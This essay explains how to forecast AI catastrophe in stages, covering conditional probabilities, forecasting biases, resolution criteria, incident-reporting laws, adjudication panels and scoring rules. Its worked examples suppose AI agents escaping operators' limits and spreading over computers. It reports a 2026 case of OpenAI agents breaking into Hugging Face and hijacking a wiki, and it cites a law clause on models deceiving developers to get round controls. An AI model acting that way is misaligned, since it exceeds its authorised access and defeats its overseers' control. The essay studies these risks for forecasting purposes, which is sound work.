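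*'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay written for a competition on AI forecasting, provides some evidence on the size of the effect. Its 42 survey respondents estimated steps much like Carlsmith's, assuming that someone builds human-level AI, and also estimated the risk of catastrophe directly. The product of their average answers for the steps was 18.7%, against 23.2% for the direct question. Among the 14 who considered themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%. Soares compared his own estimates and got 69% with six stages and 77% with three. Using more stages gave a lower number each time, but the differences are far too small to explain why Soares and Carlsmith differ so widely. The respondents gave both kinds of answer in one sitting and may have tried to make them agree, so the true effect could be larger. The direct answers may also have been less accurate than the staged ones.

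### Why the equation survives the criticism

The chain rule guarantees a correct total for any number of stages, provided each stage's probability is correct given the stages before it. If the total is wrong, either the forecaster has treated an optional step as required, or some of the probabilities don't reflect what an observer would have learned from the earlier steps. If the earlier stages make the next one almost certain, its probability might be 98%, and including it barely lowers the total. Forecasters can test their numbers by splitting a stage in two. A stage at 40% might become two steps at 50% and 80%, which still multiply to 40%. If the total falls after the split, at least one of the numbers needs rechecking.

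Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman, who had multiplied the probabilities of many stages to estimate the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. In a reply below Yudkowsky's post, Kaufman said that his probabilities were conditional, and that he had left out other routes because he thought one was far more likely than the rest. He also asked for more examples of the method's use before anyone called it a fallacy. That request is reasonable, because Silver's forecast is famous because it failed, and one failure can't show that staged estimates are too low in general.

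Carlsmith replied to Soares that some claims do need many things to be true, such as the claim that somebody will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after winning the lottery. In his view, a good breakdown lists as many separate conditions as the claim contains and no more. If one hidden cause drives several stages, he would make it a separate premise. For Silver's list, that premise might have been "Trump is a very effective campaigner". For a forecast about escaped agents, it might be that defenders generally lack the means to remove them.

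A more recent dispute suggests that forecasters can know about the problem and still disagree about whether they have avoided it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, reviewing a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, divided AI catastrophe into five stages with chances of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. He said each estimate assumed that the earlier safeguards had failed. Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, argued that Bentham's Bulldog had still relied on general caution about each step, which Harms thought made little sense when the forecaster is supposed to be picturing a specific world where several safeguards have already failed. Harms showed that the same habit can also inflate a risk. If someone divides the coming century into years and cautiously gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each, the chance of extinction over the century comes out at 63%.

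### When there is more than one route

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, calls a risk model conjunctive if the disaster requires several conditions together, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. Real disasters usually involve both structures. A single staged scenario is conjunctive, so it gives the probability of only one path to the harm, which can be much lower than the probability of the harm by any path.

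The imaginary forecaster above gave 2% to $1 billion of damage by escaped agents. Suppose the same person gives 3% to equal damage by criminals with a stolen model, and 4% to a failure of AI systems that run a power grid. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is

1 − (0.98 × 0.97 × 0.96) = 8.7%.

If the three scenarios could never happen in the same year, the total probability would be 9%. If they tended to happen together, it would be lower, but never below 4%, the probability of the most likely one. The risk of $1 billion of damage is therefore at least twice, and probably about four times, the 2% probability of the first scenario, in which escaped agents cause the damage.

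A route can also reach its outcome without one of its listed steps. Suppose a forecaster lists "the developer fails to notice the escape" as a required step with a 30% chance, and gives wide propagation a 20% chance if that happens. Multiplying the two gives 6%. If agents would also have a 5% chance of spreading widely when the developer does notice, that adds 3.5 percentage points (70% × 5%), and the total becomes 9.5%.

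Carlsmith acknowledges that his 5% is a lower bound for this reason. For instance, a company might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or researchers might build one out of curiosity, without a strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases, and told Soares that he doubted they made up as much as half the risk.

Soares's own model instead lists things that must go right for humanity to survive, including enough time to prepare, a solution to the alignment problem, and an organisation competent enough to recognise the solution and use it. Failure at any of these leads to catastrophe, which he considers more than 90% likely within our lifetimes. He illustrates the argument with numbers he doesn't endorse. He supposes a 50% chance of at least twenty years to prepare, a 75% chance that the technical problem is fairly easy, and a 60% chance of a competent research culture.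 If survival needs all three, its probability is 22.5% and the probability of catastrophe is 77.5%. Carlsmith's 5% estimate for catastrophe came from similarly moderate-looking numbers.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but objected that the three conditions aren't strictly necessary, because a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy version of the problem. Soares accepts that his requirements are correlated, since a world able to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Three independent requirements, each with a 50% chance of being met, give a 12.5% chance of survival, but the chance is 50% if a single fact about human competence decides all three.

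Carlsmith and Soares disagree about what happens by default. Carlsmith's structure has survival as the result unless six things go wrong, while Soares expects catastrophe unless several things go right. Multiplying the probabilities doesn't show which starting point is better. Soares recommends listing both what must go wrong for catastrophe and what must go right for survival, which is good advice for anyone making a staged forecast. If the first list gives a 5% chance of catastrophe and the second gives a 22.5% chance of survival, 72.5% of the probability is unaccounted for, and the forecaster needs to find out which steps on each list weren't necessary.

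### Vivid stories and long lists

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a combination of events to be likelier than one of those events alone. At a forecasting congress in 1982, they asked one group of professionals how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to suspend diplomatic relations completely in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the same suspension would occur. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for both events. The suspension occurs whenever both events do, so the second estimate should not have been higher. Adding the invasion made the suspension seem likelier because it gave a reason for it.

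A detailed AI scenario, with a particular company and a motive for each decision, can seem more likely than the bare claim that agents will escape, even though each added detail can only lower its probability. Dividing the scenario into stages helps counter this error, known as the conjunction fallacy, because the forecaster has to assign a probability to each detail.

A list of routes can lead people to underestimate the routes it leaves out. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of the reasons why a car might fail to start. Those who saw the full version attributed about 47% of failures to the starting system, the ignition, vandalism and "all other problems" together. Other participants saw a version without the first three of these branches. They should have put about 47% in "all other problems", but on average put only 14% there. Experienced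 mechanics made the same kind of error. A forecaster who draws one path to an AI disaster and adds a line for "other routes" will probably give that line much too low a probability.

Listing more possibilities also introduces a bias. According to the support theory of Tversky and Koehler (1994), people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves, and they give a higher probability when the description spells out the possibilities. In one of their studies, students put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. When the question listed heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the answers added up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32% to 53%. The broad categories therefore totaled 90% and the detailed ones 126%, when both should have totaled 100%.

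These biases have opposite effects, since adding steps to a chain tends to lower the estimate and adding items to a list of routes tends to raise it. A questioner can therefore raise or lower the estimate without offering any new evidence about AI. Forecasters should publish a direct estimate of the outcome beside the product of the stages, and re-examine both if they differ greatly.

### Stories built from the likeliest next step

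Many scenario writers start from the present and repeatedly choose the most likely next event until they reach an ending. The resulting story is often not the most likely one. Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government leaves an AI company alone and a 40% chance that it intervenes. If it leaves the company alone, events could go in three directions, the most likely of which has a 35% chance. If it intervenes, it has a 90% chance of stopping the project. A writer who always chooses the most likely next event will have the government stay out and reach an ending with a 21% chance overall. Intervention that stops the project has a 36% chance overall, but the writer excluded it at the first step, where intervention was the less likely option.

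Even the most likely story can be very improbable. If each of ten steps independently has a 70% chance of going as expected, all ten do so only about 3% of the time. A typical future contains about three surprises, which the story's writer can't specify in advance.

Stories of this kind also tend to place events too early. A step can finish early by at most its planned duration, but it can finish late by much more than that. For example, three consecutive steps might each have a 50% chance of taking six months, a 30% chance of taking a year and a 20% chance of taking three years. A story that gives each step its most likely duration ends after 18 months. If the steps are independent, the median total is 36 months, and the chance of finishing in 18 is only one in eight. The bias is weaker if the steps share a cause. If a single factor, such as the supply of computing power, determined all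 three durations, the 18-month story would have a 50% chance.

*AI 2027* partly follows this approach, choosing what seemed most likely at each point while trying to keep the whole course plausible. Measured progress in 2025 was slower than in the scenario, as this reasoning would suggest, though a single year is too short to identify the cause. A scenario writer can correct for the bias by drawing each step's length at random from its full range, repeating this several thousand times, and publishing the median finishing date beside the story.

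## Writing resolution criteria for each stage

A forecaster who has put a probability on each stage still has to state how anyone will find out whether it happened. Usable resolution criteria have six parts:

1. An event, worded clearly enough to pass the clairvoyance test.
2. A threshold, such as a number of computers or deaths.
3. Two dates: the last day on which the event can happen, and a later day by which evidence of it must be public.
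4. A source of evidence, with a substitute in case that source stops publishing.
5. An adjudicator with no stake in the answer.
6. Rules for the awkward cases that the forecaster can foresee.

If one part of the criteria is missing, people can disagree about the answer even when they agree on the facts. In 2025 the prediction market Polymarket asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to the NATO summit in late June in a black jacket and matching trousers. Several news organisations called the outfit a suit, but other observers insisted it wasn't. The rules named a consensus of credible reporting as the source, but there was none. Owners of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on Polymarket's disputes, and they settled on No. By then trading on the question had passed $200 million.

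Everyone had seen the same photographs, so more evidence would not have helped. One clause defining a suit as "a jacket and trousers of the same cloth, whatever shirt or shoes he wears with them" would have settled the matter.

Forecasting questions about AI often have vague resolution criteria. On the forecasting site Manifold, a question titled *If humanity is still alive in 2035, what will be the reason?* offers answers such as an international moratorium and an "AI winter". It resolves by "public evidence and expert consensus to the extent possible", without naming any experts. Experts disagree today about how dangerous AI is, so they are unlikely to agree in 2035 on why humanity survived.

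### Triggers and late disclosure

The organisation running an AI system often knows about a trigger before anyone else, and it may fear lawsuits or bad publicity if it speaks up. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had broken in, and that OpenAI revealed on 21 July that the agents were its own. If a question had asked whether OpenAI's agents would break into another company by 18 July, an adjudicator ruling that evening would have had no grounds for a Yes, although it was the correct answer.

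In that case the victim detected and announced the attack. If the agents had misbehaved only inside OpenAI's own network, there would have been no outside victim to report it.

A stage could be resolved using reports that companies must file with a regulator, but the laws requiring these reports set their own conditions for filing, and the stage's trigger can easily fail to meet them. In July 2025, only China and the European Union had such laws for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares.

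California's SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident", and the law lists four kinds (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Three of them require actual harm, such as a loss of control that injures someone. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. State officials concluded that the July attack did not meet the threshold, according to Pho's *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026). A question that relied on SB 53 reports would therefore have missed the best-known trigger of the year. In November a state report made a non-binding recommendation to widen incident reporting, among other measures (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading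 AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

European filings are an unreliable guide too. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that OpenAI filed after its agents hijacked the wiki, although nobody had shown any measurable harm. The Commission confirmed that OpenAI filed no formal report on another security incident, known as "RubyGems", although the EU's AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, 2026). An adjudicator who counted filings would therefore have included the wiki incident but missed RubyGems.

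Unreleased models are another gap. As TNW explains, the EU duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI had never released the model mainly responsible for the July attack. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the attack was still reportable, but that future incidents may not be.

A report may stay secret even after a company files it, because California exempts these reports from its public records law. From January 2027, the state will publish only a yearly summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents. If agents escaped in the last week of December 2027, the company might report it in January 2028, and the public might first see it in the summary for 2029, as one unnamed incident among several.

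Forecasters can deal with much of this by setting the two dates well apart, perhaps by a year, and by accepting evidence from victims, courts and independent investigators as well as from the company. They also need to say whether they are forecasting the event itself or a Yes resolution. Suppose there is a 40% chance that agents escape this year and, if they do, a 50% chance that the public learns of it before the evidence deadline. The question then has a 20% chance of resolving Yes. A forecaster who answers 40% will look too pessimistic over many such questions, even if 40% is the correct chance of an escape. It is best to publish both the chance of an escape and the chance of a Yes resolution.

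Secrecy also distorts estimates of the next stage, propagation. If 10 out of 100 escapes spread to other organisations, the victims might make all 10 public, while companies disclose only 9 of the 90 they contained. The public would then know of 19 escapes, 10 of which spread, and might conclude that an escape has a 53% chance of spreading, when the true figure is 10%. A conditional question about propagation should therefore state that its condition is a publicly known escape, because forecasters ought to give a much higher probability for those than for escapes in general.

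### Counting the spread

Criteria for propagation need a count, a duration and a definition of containment. The count can be ambiguous. When researchers at the University of California, Santa Barbara, took control of a botnet called Torpig for ten days in 2009, they saw about 1.2 million internet addresses but only about 180,000 infected machines, because many machines changed address. A question with a threshold of "a million computers" could have resolved either way, depending on which of the two the adjudicator counted.

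The forecaster also has to choose whether to count the machines held at one time or the total over the episode. Agents that seize 30,000 machines a day and lose them all by the next morning will have held 900,000 in a month, but never more than 30,000 at once. The number held at one time is the better measure for a claim like Amodei's, which is about a botnet that persists.

No public body keeps an official count of computers controlled by AI agents, so the adjudicator will probably have to combine estimates from security companies. The method of combining them can determine how the question resolves. If the threshold is 100,000 machines and two companies estimate 60,000 and 150,000, the ordinary average is 105,000 and the question resolves Yes. The geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together, is about 95,000, so the question would resolve No. The geometric mean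 is usually better for estimates that differ by a large factor, because one very high figure affects it less. Either method would do if the forecaster names it beforehand.

Requiring a minimum duration, such as seven days in a row, excludes a brief surge that defenders clear up overnight. Agents may lie dormant for longer than the fourteen-day waiting period for containment. If a surviving copy starts spreading again on day twenty, the criteria must specify whether this counts as the same episode or a new one. Treating it as the same episode makes more sense, since the defenders hadn't removed all the agents.

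### How much harm counts

Tournaments and legislators have set several thresholds for serious harm from AI, and these differ enormously. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 forecasters estimated the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe and the probability that it would cause human extinction. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, define a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, and extinction as a human population below 5,000.

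New York's RAISE Act now uses the same definition of catastrophic risk as California's law (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act*). DLA Piper (2025) gives the definition for the EU's AI Act.

| Threshold | Harm to people | Other harm | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, catastrophe | More than 10% of humans die within five years | None | AI is the cause |
| Tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people remain | None | AI is the cause |
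| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Death or serious injury of more than 50 people in a single incident | More than $1 billion of property damage or loss in a single incident | A frontier model "materially" contributes, through one of three kinds of conduct |
| EU AI Act, "serious incident" | One death, or serious harm to one person's health | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | An AI system's failure "directly or indirectly" leads to the harm |

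A tenth of humanity is about 820 million people, roughly 16 million times the number in the American laws. An AI disaster that killed 10,000 people would be among the worst industrial accidents in history. It would far exceed both legal thresholds but fall far short of the tournament's. People who argue about whether "AI catastrophe" is likely may have different rows of this table in mind. A forecaster can avoid this problem by giving a probability for each of several death tolls, such as 50, 10,000, a million and 10% of humanity.

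Each definition also has gaps, which carry over to any forecast that uses it. A five-year window excludes slow disasters. If AI killed 100 million people a year for nine years, the deaths would exceed a tenth of today's population, but no five-year period would reach the threshold. The American laws count harm from "a single incident", so a hundred separate accidents with one death each would not qualify, though each could qualify under the EU's definition. The American laws also count serious injuries, so an incident can qualify without killing anyone.

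The criteria also need to define which financial losses count. Property in the American laws can be intangible, which probably includes data. The New York State Senate's text of the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* excludes any fall in the value of shares. This matters because a frightening but harmless incident could easily cut a large AI company's market value by more than $1 billion within minutes.

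The EU's wording is the hardest to apply. DLA Piper notes that many of the terms are vague or undefined in the Act. Read literally, "serious and irreversible disruption" of infrastructure might exclude a three-day national blackout because the power comes back on, though any resulting death would qualify by itself.

Forecasters who borrow a legal threshold should copy its wording into the question rather than cite the law, because the law may be amended. In December 2025, the figure in New York's RAISE Act was 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The governor signed the final version, with the lower figure, on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A question written that winter about harm "as defined in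 the RAISE Act" would have changed meaning a few months later.

### Deciding whether AI caused it

The phrases in the last column of the table can give different answers in the same case. Suppose criminals use an AI model to write part of a program that locks a hospital's computers. An ambulance has to take a patient to another town, and the patient dies on the way. The model contributed indirectly to the death, which might be enough for the EU if the case counts as an AI system's failure. Whether the model "materially" contributed depends on how much of the program it wrote and whether the criminals could have managed without the model. SB 53 gives no percentage for a material contribution, but it does exclude harm from a model combined with other software if the model made no such contribution.

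Courts may eventually decide such cases, but forecasters can't count on an early ruling. The RAISE Act expressly lets a large developer argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm, and a company facing a large claim will probably do so.

Forecasters can use a simple rule and count harm that would not have happened without the AI system's actions. This works for the ambulance if the panel thinks the criminals would have failed without the model. It works less well when two causes would each have been enough. If a storm and a group of escaped agents both cut off a city's electricity on the same night, either alone would have caused the blackout, so under this rule neither is responsible. The criteria can deal with this by counting only the extra harm. If the storm alone would have cut power for one day and the agents extended the outage to five, the harm from the last four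 days counts.

For a forecast about misaligned AI, the adjudicator must also decide whether the system was acting against its operator's wishes. This question fits best in the trigger, where the evidence is mostly instructions and logs. The outcome question then has to cover only the link between the system's actions and the harm.

### Panels for questions without a public source

When no public source can answer a question, the usual solution is to ask a panel. In *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, Sempere suggests a "resolution council" whose best estimate settles such questions. Many questions on the list are worded to use the council's estimate, including one about how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models.

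Sempere also points out that a council wouldn't necessarily know more than the forecasters about some questions, such as how much of the risk of extinction or permanent AI takeover comes from the first training run of a given size. The council could give an answer, but there would be little point in using it to resolve the question. This objection is convincing for questions about the size of a risk, because nobody can observe a probability, but it is weaker for questions about past events. Sempere's list includes the question of whether certain future models will send unauthorised copies of themselves across the internet, marked as possibly too difficult to resolve. A panel with access to a company's logs could often answer a question like that, and would then know much more than the forecasters.

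Critics can also object that a panel may share the forecasters' views, since people who know enough about AI to judge an incident have usually taken a side. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the concerned participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. If a panel came entirely from one of these groups, its views could affect whether it read an ambiguous log as misalignment or as an ordinary software fault.

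Choosing superforecasters to judge other superforecasters carries a similar risk. The 2022 tournament rewarded participants on long-range questions partly for predicting others' answers. Superforecasters did better than experts at this, but only because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar suggests this may be because they are a fairly small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

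Adding members to a panel doesn't correct a bias they all share. If three members each have a 10% chance of misjudging a case, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong about 2.8% of the time. If they always err together, the majority will be wrong 10% of the time, even on a panel of thirty.

It helps to let each side choose one panel member and have those two choose a chair. The members should have no money or reputation at stake, and should preferably not see the forecasts before they rule. The forecaster can test the criteria by asking the members to rule separately, in writing, on four or five past incidents. If they disagree, the wording probably needs work, and it is much easier to fix before anyone has made a forecast.

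The panel should also answer narrow questions. The question "Did the agents run on computers outside the operator's written limits?" leaves less room for a member's general views than "Was this a loss of control?"

### Three questions about escaped agents

The questions below are for a scenario in which AI agents escape and spread across the internet. The same panel of three, chosen as above, decides each question by majority and answers Yes if the event more likely than not happened. It considers evidence public by 31 December 2028 and rules by 31 January 2029. All dates are in UTC.

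A first draft of the trigger question might be:

> Will an AI agent start running in 2027 on a computer that its operator had not authorised it to use? The question resolves Yes if the operator confirms it.

Suppose that security researchers find agents at work on stolen servers in October 2027, and no company ever admits to running them. They may have escaped from a laboratory. A criminal may also have launched them, in which case they are doing as they were told. Between 16 and 21 July 2026 the public was in much the same position about the agents that had broken into Hugging Face. Under the draft, a company could force a No by keeping quiet. A better version is:

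> Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will an AI agent run for at least an hour on a computer that its operator had not authorised it to use? An agent runs on a computer if software there carries out steps chosen by an AI model, wherever the model is stored. The operator's written limits determine what it authorised. The panel may rely on evidence from the operator, a victim, a government agency, a court or an independent investigator. The answer is Yes only if the panel finds it more likely than not that the agent exceeded its operator's limits.

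The clause about written limits covers a test in which staff tell the agents that everything is simulated but connect them to the real internet by mistake. The question will still resolve No if an escape is well hidden, so forecasters have to allow for secrecy in their probabilities.

The propagation question starts as:

> If the trigger question resolves Yes, will the escaped agents hold 100,000 computers for seven days?

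Suppose the agents control about 120,000 computers at any moment, but defenders clean each machine within a day and the agents replace it with another. They have held more than 100,000 computers all week, yet they have held no single computer for more than a day. Both readings of the draft are reasonable. The rewritten question chooses one:

> If the trigger question resolves Yes, will agents from a single escape be running on at least 100,000 computers, spread over at least ten organisations, on each of seven consecutive days within 90 days of that escape? The computers may change from day to day. Virtual machines rented through one account count as one computer. The panel takes the geometric mean of the estimates published by security companies and government agencies, and needs at least two independent estimates to resolve the question Yes. The spread counts as contained once the agents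 have gained no new computers for fourteen days. Surviving copies that start to spread again within the 90 days still belong to the same escape. If the trigger question resolves No, this question is void.

The outcome question can borrow its figures from the American laws, though it counts only deaths and leaves out injuries:

> If the propagation question resolves Yes, will the agents cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion of damage within 180 days of the escape?

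Imagine that the agents disable the records of forty hospitals during a winter flu epidemic. In the following weeks 300 more people die than usual for the season. No death certificate mentions AI, and doctors can't tell which of the patients would have survived with working computers. Meanwhile several governments shut down data centres as a precaution, at a cost of $3 billion. The draft doesn't tell the panel whether to count the deaths or the $3 billion. The final version does:

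> If the propagation question resolves Yes, will agents from an escape that met its threshold cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage in 2027 US dollars, within 180 days of that escape? Deaths and damage count if they would not have happened in that period without the agents' actions. The panel may use statistical estimates of extra deaths. It takes the central estimate from the latest official study, or makes its own if no such study is public by the evidence deadline. Damage includes repairs, destroyed data and income lost while systems were down, but not falls in share prices. The cost of precautionary shutdowns does not count, and the panel reports it separately. If the propagation question resolves No or is void, this question is void.

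Suppose an official study then attributes 120 of the 300 extra deaths to the failed computers, with a 95% range of 20 to 220. The central estimate is above 50, so the question resolves Yes, even though the range extends below 50. If the study's errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true number exceeds 50 is about 91%.

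## Scoring a forecast stage by stage

Once the panel has ruled on the stages, someone has to compare its answers with the forecaster's probabilities. Two formulas are in common use.

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the answer, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. If a forecaster gives a trigger an 80% chance, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* averages these scores when there are several questions.

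The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. With natural logarithms (ln), a forecast that gives the trigger an 80% chance scores ln 0.8 = −0.22 if the trigger happens and ln 0.2 = −1.61 if it doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and lower scores are worse.

### Proper scoring and calibration

A simpler formula would use the plain gap between forecast and answer, without squaring it, but this would encourage people to misreport their beliefs. Suppose a forecaster believes that an escape has a 30% chance and reports some probability q. The expected gap is

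0.3 × (1 − q) + 0.7 × q = 0.3 + 0.4q,

which is smallest when q is 0. Anyone who thought a disaster less likely than not would do best to call it impossible. With the Brier score, the expected result is

0.3 × (1 − q)² + 0.7 × q² = (q − 0.3)² + 0.21,

which is smallest when q is 0.3, the forecaster's real belief. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, and strictly proper if every other report has a worse one. The Brier and logarithmic scores are both strictly proper. The guarantee assumes that forecasters want the best average score. Someone who hopes to become famous for one bold call may still exaggerate.

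A forecaster is well calibrated if their probabilities match how often the events happen. In *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, Yudkowsky gives the example of people who say they are 90% sure but are right only about seven times in ten, which makes them poorly calibrated. People who say 98% a thousand times and are wrong only five times are also poorly calibrated, because they should have been more confident.

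Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecast useful. If agents escape from one laboratory in ten each year, a forecaster who gives every laboratory a 10% chance is well calibrated but can't tell anyone which laboratory to worry about. Given ten laboratories, another forecaster might assign 90% to the one where agents escape and 1% to each of the others. The average Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.09 for the first forecaster and about 0.001 for the second.

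Measuring calibration takes many questions. According to the essay *the forecasting proficiency test*, by a participant in the original Good Judgment Project, it takes about 100 to separate consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. A single staged forecast has only three questions, so its score can show which of two forecasts did better in this case but gives little evidence of who is the better forecaster.

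### Two forecasters with the same 10%

The logarithmic score suits staged forecasts because it gives the same total however the forecaster divides the chain. Yudkowsky derives the rule from this requirement. In his example, a button makes a light flash red, green or blue. A player gives green a 60% chance on the first press, and gives blue a 25% chance on the second press if green comes first. The joint forecast for green and then blue is 15%. If that happens, the player should get the same total from two separate scores as from one score on the 15%. Probabilities along a chain multiply and scores add, so the score has to be a logarithm. For three stages,

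ln P(T and S and O) = ln P(T) + ln P(S given T) + ln P(O given T and S).

Forecaster A gives 0.8 to the trigger, 0.5 to propagation if the trigger happens, and 0.25 to the societal outcome if both happen. Forecaster B gives 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 for the same stages. Both have a joint forecast of 10%, so you can't tell them apart by their forecasts of the catastrophe alone. A thinks escapes are likely and usually end without great harm, while B thinks they are unlikely but certain to be disastrous if they spread.

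Suppose that the trigger happens and propagation does not. On a single question about catastrophe, each forecaster gave 90% to the correct answer and scores ln 0.9 = −0.11. The stage scores are

A: ln 0.8 + ln 0.5 = −0.22 − 0.69 = −0.92

B: ln 0.2 + ln 0.5 = −1.61 − 0.69 = −2.30.

A gave this course of events a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) and B gave it 10%, so the evidence favours A's forecast by 4 to 1. The whole difference comes from the trigger, because A and B agreed about propagation. The table lists the scores for every possible ending.

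| What happens | Single question, A and B | Stages, A | Stages, B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trigger | −0.11 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Trigger only | −0.11 | −0.92 | −2.30 |
| Trigger and propagation, but no societal outcome | −0.11 | −1.20 | Minus infinity |
| All three stages | −2.30 | −2.30 | −2.30 |

The single question never separates the two forecasters, whereas the stage scores separate them in every case except the full catastrophe.

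Brier scores don't add up in this way. If all three stages happened, the sum would be 0.85 for A and 0.89 for B, although both had given that outcome a probability of exactly 10%. The Brier score is still proper for each stage, so it makes sense to report it stage by stage and leave out the total.

The usual objection to the logarithmic rule is that it can give a score of minus infinity, as it did to B. B said that harm was certain once the agents had spread, and no later success could make up for being wrong. The economist Reinhard Selten complained that the rule makes it an "unforgivable sin" to call something impossible when it is only extremely improbable. McCutcheon, in *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring*, replies that the penalty is fair, since someone who truly gave an event no chance would accept every bet against it and lose them all if it happened. He adds that forecasters can easily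 avoid an infinite penalty, because giving the event even a one-in-a-trillion chance limits the penalty to about 40 bits (28 in the units used here) if it happens.

Selten also thought the logarithmic score too sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities, which people can rarely judge. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, prefers this score but concedes that it often differs little from the Brier score in practice. The two differ a lot for rare events such as catastrophes. If one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens, their Brier scores are almost the same (0.98 and 1.00), but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. The organiser can reduce this sensitivity by announcing beforehand that forecasts below, say, 0.1% will be scored as 0.1%, and those above 99.9% as 99.9%. B would then have scored −9.2 in the third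 row.

### Void questions

If the trigger never happens, the questions on propagation and the societal outcome are void, and the forecasts for them can't be checked. In the example above, propagation fails, so the question on the societal outcome is void. A and B disagreed most on that question, with A at 25% and B at 100%, and A's 4-to-1 advantage doesn't show which of them is right about it.

Some scoring methods accidentally give credit for void questions. McCutcheon imagines a coin toss, after which a die is rolled only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance. If the die is rolled, Amy thinks it has a one-in-three chance of showing a six, and Beatrice thinks one in two. The coin lands heads, so nobody rolls the die. If an organiser treats the experiment as one question with three possible answers and adds up the squared gaps between forecast and outcome,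 Amy scores 0.14 and Beatrice 0.135. Beatrice wins with the lower score because of her forecast for the die. The logarithmic score avoids this problem by giving both women ln 0.7. Separate Brier scores for each stage also avoid it, provided the organiser leaves out the void stage for everyone.

Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that honesty is still a forecaster's best policy when a question will probably be void, as long as there is some chance it will be scored. This is because multiplying every expected score by the same number doesn't change which answer is best. But the incentive to do research is much weaker. If the organiser offers $1,000 for a good answer on propagation, the offer is worth at most $200 to B, who thinks the question has an 80% chance of being void.

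Organisers sometimes ask conditional questions in pairs, such as how likely a catastrophe is if governments slow AI development and how likely it is if they don't. One of the two will always be void, because its condition won't be met. The difference between the answers also doesn't measure the effect of a slowdown. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why with the example of mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, because governments are more likely to impose a mandate when the epidemic is severe. Similarly, governments may slow AI development only after something has gone badly wrong.

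### What repeated escapes can reveal

Observers can learn little about how often escapes spread from one escape, but much more from twenty. Suppose one forecaster gives each escape a 50% chance of spreading to ten organisations and another gives it 10%. If two of the twenty spread that far, the first forecaster's total score is −13.9 and the second's is −6.5, which means the second gave this record about 1,600 times the probability that the first did. The twenty escapes therefore test forecasts for the propagation stage well, whereas a single year might have left that stage void.

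The calculation assumes the twenty cases are independent. If they all involved the same model escaping through the same flaw, and the same security company stopped eighteen of them, they would be closer to one case than to twenty as evidence. The calculation also assumes the next escape will resemble the earlier ones, but a defence that stopped eighteen weak agents may fail against the first strong one.

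Small events give even less information about the last stage. If 300 escapes caused no catastrophe, observers could be fairly confident that the chance of catastrophe per escape was below 1%, since a 1% chance would produce at least one catastrophe in 300 escapes about 95% of the time. But a 0.5% chance would also fit the record quite well, and at that rate 300 more escapes would have a 78% chance of causing at least one catastrophe. A long run of harmless escapes can therefore refute the view that most escapes end in disaster, but it doesn't show that escapes are safe.

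### When nobody may be left to keep score

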